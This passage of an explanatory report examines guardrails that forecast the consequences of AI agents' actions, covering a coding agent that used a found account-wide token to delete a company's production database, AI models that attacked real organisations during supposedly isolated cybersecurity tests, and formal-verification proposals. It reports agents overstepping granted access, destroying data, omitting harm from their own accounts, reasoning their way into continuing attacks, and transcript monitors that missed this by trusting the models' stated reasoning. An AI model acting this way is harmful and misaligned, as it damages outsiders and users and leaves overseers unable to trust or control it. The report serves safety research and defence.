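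The second cause would remain even with perfect checks. Suppose an agent adds a line to a computer's scheduler that empties a folder every midnight. The sandbox reproduces the action exactly, adding the line to a configuration file and deleting nothing, so the gate approves it. When the scheduler deletes the files at midnight, the agent is doing nothing, so the gate has no action to check. The simulation's horizon was too short to include the deletion. The water tank's shield, which works backwards from failures, avoids this problem within its model.

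A written forecast might do better here than the sandbox, because a language model can recognise from the line's text that it will delete files. Running the sandbox past midnight would also work in this case, but longer runs generally require a forecast of what the agent and everyone else will do in the meantime.

A sandbox also has a boundary. *AOSpec* (2026), a system that speeds up agents by trying out actions early, relies on sandboxes that can isolate and undo changes to files and running programs. It excludes actions whose effects it cannot isolate. Emailing a customer would be one such action, because a trial run either sends the email or leaves out the customer's reaction.

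### Correct forecasts that agents don't use

A guardrail can also fail when the forecast is right. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., January 2026) tested nine vision-language models that could simulate an action before taking it. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so it left nothing out and made no errors. Even so, the average success rate fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the models, rose by 1 or 2 points for two, and stayed the same for one.

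Many models seldom used the simulator. GPT-5 used it in 21% of these tasks and one Qwen model in 7%, although a Llama model used it almost every time. In a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, five of the nine models used it less than 1% of the time. Across the experiments, agents misused about 15% of the forecasts they obtained. Some planned repeatedly without acting, and others simulated only their first guess and took a plausible result as confirmation. Requiring a simulation before every action worsened performance further.

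These tests measured the competence of older models. Zhao and colleagues tested newer agents, which requested an optional forecast in only 25–47% of digital workflows and at most 16% of household tasks. In the digital workflows, the agents changed their next action after about 90% of forecasts, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions corrected to safe ones was between 0% and 20%.

Two of their recorded runs show why it matters which part failed. In the first, an agent preparing to submit a compliance report requested a forecast because the filing was irreversible. The forecaster predicted no violations, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent used the forecast as intended, but the forecast was wrong.

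In the second case, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the new forecast still mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it. The hazard was inside the model boundary, and the forecaster had identified it correctly the first time, so a larger model of the kitchen would not have helped. A rule against pouring beside a live strip, applied without exceptions, would have prevented the pour.

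Suppose that the input, the horizon and the rules cover the relevant danger for 80% of harmful actions, that the forecaster recognises 75% of those dangers, and that the agent acts on 85% of the warnings. The guardrail then prevents

$$0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.51$$

or about half of the harmful actions. A gate that the agent cannot ignore raises this to 60%, and a perfect forecaster without such a gate raises it to 68%. Together they prevent 80%. To prevent the rest, the engineers would have to give the forecaster more information, a longer horizon or better rules.

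## A coding agent that deleted a production database in 2026

A forecaster can't predict what a command will affect unless its input includes what the agent's credentials allow. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it used a token with far more access than its task needed. A company called Railway hosted PocketOS's systems.

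### One request, nine seconds

The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent took an access token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

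The volume held the live ("production") data, and its backups disappeared from view with it. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was watching the agent at the time and could do nothing. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy.

Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, according to Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

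Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers can restrict tokens to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that this one had the broadest scope, the whole account. He conceded that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which scope to pick. The token worked in production, and Crane says he didn't know it could delete volumes.

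When Crane asked the agent what had gone wrong, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments. This explanation, which Crane called a confession, was generated by a language model after the event and isn't a record of how the agent chose the command. Agents' accounts of harm are generally poor evidence. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm. The mismatch at PocketOS is evident without the agent's explanation, since the task was in staging but the token was valid across environments.

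The danger of this request was also documented. *Postgress volume lost* describes how a Railway customer, antjanlaban, had used the same request eleven days earlier and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

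### An upper bound from permissions and dependencies

Engineers can put an upper bound on an agent's reach in a computer system without predicting what the agent will do. They list the system's resources and draw an arrow from $x$ to $y$ if changing $x$ can change $y$. The following graph shows a simplified system like the one at PocketOS.

```
account-wide token
 |
 +--> custom domains -----> booking app
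 |
 +--> staging volume -----> staging database -----> staging app
 |         +--------------> staging backups
 |
 +--> production volume --> production database --> booking app
           +--------------> production backups
```

Let $P(c)$ be the resources that a credential $c$ can change directly, and let $R(c)$ be those resources plus everything that the arrows lead to from them. Let $M$ be the set of resources that the safety check models. The check may decide alone only if

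$$R(c) \subseteq M$$

If this fails, the agent needs a narrower credential or a person's approval.

Suppose the check was built for work in staging, so $M$ contains the staging volume, database, backups and app. For the account-wide token, $R(c)$ contains nine resources, and five of them are outside the model:

$$R(c) \setminus M = \{\text{domains, booking app, production volume, production database, production backups}\}$$

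The check therefore stops the request whether or not the agent has misidentified the volume, because the decision depends on what the token could change.

The same calculation shows which narrower tokens would have helped.

| Credential | Resources outside the staging model | Can it delete live data? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 5 | yes |
| Production environment only | 5 | yes |
| Domains only | 2 (domains and booking app) | no |
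| Staging environment only | 0 | no |

A token limited to production could still delete the live volume, even if it was issued only to manage the live site's domains. That job needs a token limited by operation. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access but describes only one as limited by operation, a login method for third-party apps where the user grants specific permissions.

The table assumes that the agent uses the credential it was given, but the agent at PocketOS used one it found. The graph therefore has to start from the agent, with an arrow to every file it can read and from each file to every token in it. An agent with a staging-only credential passes the test at first, but it fails once the graph includes an arrow to a file that holds the account-wide token, because it can then reach all nine resources.

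In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured how often agents use a password they find. They ran small open models on database tasks and planted an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, but few agents saw it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Kaya and colleagues point out that no limit on the agent's own account can prevent it from using the administrator's.

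Stored secrets can also extend the graph to other companies. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *Incident Report* that attackers broke into Railway in October 2026 and decrypted customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces. Stolen keys were then used to run up roughly $740,000 in unauthorized AI charges, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. No agent caused that loss, but an agent with access to those variables can use them to reach the same accounts.

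The bound is only as accurate as the graph. If PocketOS had drawn the graph from what Crane believed about the token, $R(c)$ would have contained only the domains and the booking app. The permissions have to come from the provider's access rules, and the arrow from a volume to its backups has to come from documentation or a test. A missing arrow is an omission like any other, but a list of permissions is much easier to complete than a list of everything a robot might damage.

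The bound can also be far too wide. An agent that makes 200 harmless changes a day with an account-wide token would need 200 approvals a day, and the person approving them would probably stop reading them. Replacing the token once with a narrower one removes the problem. Alternatively, the check can compute the reach of each request separately, by looking up which environment the volume belongs to and following the arrows from that volume alone. It would then let the deletion of the staging volume pass but not that of the production volume.

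### What to tell the agent and the approver

The computed reach of an action can also go into a warning to the model. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this on replications in which their models had usually caused harm. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. When the note named only the hazard, it caused harm in 58%. Repeating the rule in the user's message was less effective, with harm in 67% to 80% of sessions across the five models. That result is relevant to PocketOS because, according to Crane, the project's configuration already contained explicit safety rules. Even with the full warning, some models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions, so a warning can't replace a gate.

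Requiring approval worked better in the same research. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. But the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, and a busy engineer can't be expected to be as careful. Confirmation also made the agents somewhat less useful. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. A real approver who sees only "delete volume 3d2c42fb" can't easily tell what the deletion would affect, so the request should also list the production database and its backups.

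### Dry runs

A *dry run* reports what a command would change without carrying it out. It can be much more precise than the graph because it covers one command instead of everything the credential allows. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes and shows them for review before they take effect, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which had no review step.

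*Terraform*, a tool that alters cloud infrastructure to match a written configuration, can list its intended changes in a plan before making them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an agent that changed a Terraform configuration while setting up passwordless login, which destroyed the store of user accounts. Later plans would have deleted the store again, but this time the developer read the plan, understood what the deletion meant, and stopped the work.

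A dry run also depends on the records it starts from. Kaya and colleagues recount that in February 2026, an agent working for the education company DataTalks.Club ran Terraform's destroy command with an outdated record of the infrastructure, deleting the production database and its automated snapshots. A dry run from the same record would have contained the same errors.

Some engineers test a command by running it inside a database transaction, a group of changes that can be cancelled together, then inspecting the result and cancelling. Kaya and colleagues tried this with a command that drops a table of orders. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they make all pending changes permanent before they drop a table. An engineer who learned this habit on PostgreSQL would lose real data by testing the same command on MySQL.

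### Credentials that make the model true

The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and with a staging-only token that guess would have been correct. An engineer who scopes credentials this way restricts the agent to what the simulator already covers, rather than extending the simulator to cover more. Blocking the test environment's network route to production does the same. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines AI losses for insurers, concludes that PocketOS reportedly had a rule protecting production but no technical barrier to enforce it.

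To test how much restricted permissions help, Kaya and colleagues compared agents that had each database's default account with agents that had a restricted account based on the vendor's advice. The table shows the number of trials, out of 432 in each condition, in which the agent permanently destroyed protected original records.

| Database | Default account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 |
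| MySQL | 31 | 29 |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 48 | 0 |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that wipe a whole database, which the restricted account can't run. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, most came from deleting or changing rows, which an ordinary application has to be able to do. In a task about freeing disk space, agents using the restricted account tried to drop or empty a table, were denied permission, and then deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The models were much smaller than the one PocketOS used, so these rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents. But permissions that limit which tables an agent can change can't ensure that any agent, large or small, deletes the right rows.

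### Delayed deletion, separate backups and undo

If engineers can't limit an agent's reach, they can try to make the damage reversible. Within days of the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). With that delay, PocketOS could have recovered the volume on its own on Friday afternoon. But the delay only helps if someone notices in time. If an unattended agent deletes a volume at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 3 p.m. on Sunday, before the office opens on Monday.

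A backup protects against the agent only if it lies outside $R(c)$. The volume's own backups were inside it, at least as Railway documented them. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, only a separate export stored offsite survives the deletion of a volume or project. The guide suggests a daily export at 3 a.m. With that schedule, PocketOS would lose 12 hours of bookings instead of three months if the volume were deleted at 3 p.m.

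An agent may be able to delete even an offsite copy. Railway's guide uses a small program to upload the export and saves the storage key among that program's variables. It also suggests adding a step that deletes old exports. With that step added, an agent that can read the variables would be able to delete the backups too. A key that can add files but not remove or overwrite them would prevent this.

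Agents may also delete a backup because it looks like clutter. Kaya and colleagues kept a copy of the orders table beside the original. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss under default accounts, the agent destroyed only that copy. In most of these 215 trials, the agent's task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup.

In 2024 Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, a general undo system for agents. It lets a person judge an action after seeing its result, and it either reverses the action or limits the possible damage in advance. More recent undo features are often built into the systems that agents use. The database Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. In Kaya and colleagues' trials with the default account, agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra 62 times, and the snapshots recovered every loss. ClickHouse can restore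 a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. This reduced the number of trials with losses from 68 to 17, not counting one that the researchers couldn't reproduce exactly. The researchers started the recovery within seconds, and more losses would have been permanent if they had been discovered later.

Each recovery method reverses changes only in the layer it was built for. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command run inside the database had deleted a business's records. The customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS but was told that Railway could not help without backups the customer had set up, because the volume was intact and only its contents were gone. Restoring data can also leave part of a mistake in place. Kaya and colleagues found that restoring application data on MySQL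 and MariaDB brought back the lost rows but did not remove an administrator account created by mistake.

### Effects that no permission graph contains

The graph of PocketOS's system ends at the booking app, so it leaves out the people renting cars. TechRound reported that when renters arrived to collect their cars on the Saturday morning, staff could not match them with bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Recovering the data did not undo that day's disruption.

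An engineer can add "renters" to the graph by hand, with an arrow from the booking app, but has to think of doing so because no access rule produces that arrow. The rule $R(c) \subseteq M$ can't detect the missing arrow either, because both sets are built from the same list of resources.

Narrow permissions don't solve this, since an agent can do harm with a single permitted change. Suppose a rental company's agent may edit only the daily price of a car, and the check models that field perfectly. The graph contains one resource, and the test passes. If the agent doubles the price during an evacuation, some people may be unable to afford a car, and competitors' pricing programs may raise their prices too. Restoring the old price takes a second, but it doesn't help the people already turned away.

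## Cybersecurity tests that were connected to the real internet

In the earlier cases, a simulator forecast what an action would do. Here, an AI model acts inside the simulator, an artificial computer network where it tries to break into fictional companies. The same boundary question arises because the people running the tests assumed the network was sealed and so treated every attack as harmless. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which the network was connected to the real internet and the models attacked real organisations. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

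Developers use these tests to measure how well a model can attack computer systems before they release it. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model has to retrieve hidden information, called the flag, from another machine. The developer switches off the safeguards that normally block this kind of work, since they would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

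Irregular, an outside testing partner, had built the environments. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and none limited where it could look for the flag. The isolation was *stated*, in a sentence that the model read. *Enforced* isolation is a property of the network, which has to refuse every connection to the outside. If $E$ is the set of machines that the model can reach and $T$ is the set that belongs to the exercise, no attack can reach an outsider as long as

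$$E \subseteq T$$

The test for credentials that cross environments had the same form. A sentence in a prompt changes neither set. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines with live internet access, and neither company knew about it.

### What happened to the outsiders

The four incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
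|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | It entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real one | It took several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
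| Claude Mythos 5 | The model treated a public software repository as part of the exercise | 15 outside systems ran a malicious package it had published, and it entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

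The repository removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so ordinary users seem to have been unaffected.

Two of the models were working on a task that had become impossible. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software had disabled the command for ending the task. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working way to stop and a promise of no penalty. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

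### How the open connection came to light

Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its past test runs, and by 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected anything.

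Until then, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If reviewers read a random tenth of the transcripts, the chance that they see at least one of the six is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

With a random hundredth it is about 6%.

The full search still missed an incident, because the AI agent that Anthropic used for a quick search of the transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers, and among them was the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access,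 such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring, though Claude would not have seen any transcript that the first stage wrongly dismissed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem much faster. It had given the models internet access on purpose but misjudged how they would use it. According to AISI's incident report, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, starting on 25 July 2026. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. On 28 July, a security alert flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.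 AISI then began checking past transcripts, and had scanned around 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

This kind of alarm is even easier to build for a test that is supposed to be isolated. Unlike the pedestrian's wet coat, a connection to a public address appears in the system's own records. A single connection is enough to show that the test is not isolated, without anyone having to interpret what the model was thinking.

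Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Most of what is known about the four Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which was investigating its own product. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff, initially lasting eight weeks. METR's separate October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on the risk report alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra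 and Greenblatt, 2026) is an on-site study of the OpenAI incident.

### Could the models tell that the internet was real?

When the network fails to hold a model in, the model's own judgement of its surroundings is one of the few protections left. At the start, believing in a simulation was arguably reasonable. The prompt implied it, and designers of such exercises fill them with realistic detail. But the evidence should have added up. Suppose the prompt leaves a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each clue is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After $n$ independent clues, the odds that it is real are

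$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^n$$

which gives a probability of 71% after five clues and 99.8% after ten.

Mythos 5's stated view changed in the opposite direction. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then argued its way back to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might soon after the model had settled on its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

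Mythos 5 was able to recognize evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the output to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without these signs, it acted outside the test network in roughly 45% of replays. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

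In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. Neither estimate is low enough to justify going ahead. With the penalties used earlier for the robotaxi, 1 for stopping and 1,000 for hurting someone, even a 1% chance gives an expected penalty of 10 for going ahead, compared with 1 for stopping.

The internal research model tested more thoroughly whether the internet was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens on this and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Some of its evidence supported this, such as implausibly fast replies. But it counted only 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time counted 66%. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

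Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original run doesn't show that recognition reliably makes the model stop. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 400 actions to reach a 90% chance that the model had stopped. If the model's decisions resemble one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

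Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway, without knowing whose permission it had. Asked during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It apparently assumed that the organisers had arranged this, since the site was reachable and had the right name. Extra evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

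In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI found the same weaknesses when they replayed AISI's own incident with simulated responses. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm somebody, but it still attacked in every replay. When the notes also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

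Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI agent. A human who uses such tools would have the same file, so it isn't evidence that the maintainer is an AI. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

### An operational failure or a misaligned model?

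In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model through the test. The models had received false information and stuck to their assigned task, and the company thought they had sincerely believed they were in a simulation. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

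By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and described two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, meaning interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The replays had also weakened the July argument for optimism, because the research model's decision to stop may have been luck.

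The later verdict has better evidence, but it doesn't overturn the earlier one. Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network. Better-behaved models might also have left the outsiders alone despite the open connection. The evidence about the models' motives is weaker than the evidence about their behaviour. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity gave only faint hints that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements, and the company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done.

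Training probably contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right, and Anthropic suspects that this biases its models when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or program was fake. Anthropic had also tried training a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that reward accepting failure when something legitimately blocks the way. It released a version trained without those tasks, which its staff found more usable, and now considers that release a mistake. In a later comparison on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

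It is hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true in this case. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models were much better at recognising that they were in an alignment test, which could explain some or all of the improvement. Researchers can't safely check this by repeating the experiment on the real internet.

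### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor reads transcripts after the fact, including the model's written reasoning, and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the worst incident. The model kept writing that everything was simulated, and the monitor, itself a Claude model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

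Always hiding the reasoning from the monitor would cause the opposite problem. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not eventually written that it had harmed a real company. An engineer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would cause more false alarms. Neither version has independent evidence of whether the network is sealed, but the network's connection records would provide it.

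A newer monitor, which blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours. Anthropic built it after the incidents, so this result doesn't show how well it would catch new kinds of failure.

### Claims and instructions

Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August it asked its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the network is closed, and to have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. It also asked them to monitor runs in real time and to confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to search more widely.

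Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". Both sentences have much the same effect if the network is sealed. If it is open by accident, the claim that the model has no access is false, and a model that believes it will mistake a real website for part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet still applies, and the model can follow it without working out whether its surroundings are real.

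Instructions also become less effective as the model keeps working. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if three turns of its own activity had followed. In a run of 1,881 actions, a reminder in the opening prompt is far back in the context by the end, whereas a closed network blocks outside connections throughout.

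## Proposals to check advanced AI against a model of the world

The checks described so far each covered a limited system, such as a tank, a robot arm, a car or a computer account. Some researchers want to use the same design for AI systems that may become more capable than people, and whose outputs could affect power grids, medicine or the economy. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of proposals *guaranteed safe AI*. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a system's safety. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They want developers of safety-critical AI to supply a quantitative guarantee, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of a particular harm.

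The guarantee needs a safety specification and a world model, which here can be any mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It also needs a *verifier*, which checks the AI system or one of its outputs against the specification and produces a proof or a probability bound that outsiders can inspect.

The definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that is relevant to the specification, so the model need only be as complete as the specification. For example, if no rule concerns wet coats, a model without puddles meets the requirement.

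Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component.

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
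| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic that uses some learned concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the rule holds in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
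| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Grades 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Grade 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or above. But the grades rank each approach by how much safety it would provide if it succeeded, so a high grade doesn't show that a model is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at grade 4 or 5. The water tank's shield has a hand-written model, formal rules of grade 3 and a proof of grade 9, but 3,600 litres still ran onto the floor. A language model that forecasts consequences in words gets only grade 1, but its forecast would probably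 include the flood if someone told it about the loose pipe.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed the idea with £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train the controlled AI into a form that is easier to verify. The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped success would help persuade developers and governments to use powerful AI only with such safeguards.

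Nine UK teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

ARIA has since dropped much of the original plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false. A gatekeeper can't restrain an AI that people run without one.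 Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. Its first application is cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to prove properties of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page listed a further deadline for proposals on 31 October 2026.

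ARIA stopped before fully testing whether a gatekeeper could protect a power grid, so its change of plan doesn't show that a gatekeeper couldn't. But the programme has moved to software, where complete models are much easier to write because code determines most of what a program does. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US research programme, in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

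### Blocking an action when any plausible theory predicts harm

A gatekeeper with a single world model has no protection if that model is wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that keeps many *theories*, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Every theory starts with a prior weight $P(i)$. After the observations $Z$, its weight becomes

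$$P(i \mid Z) \propto P(i)\,P_i(Z)$$

where $P_i(Z)$ is the probability that theory $i$ gave to what actually happened. Theories that predicted the data well therefore gain weight.

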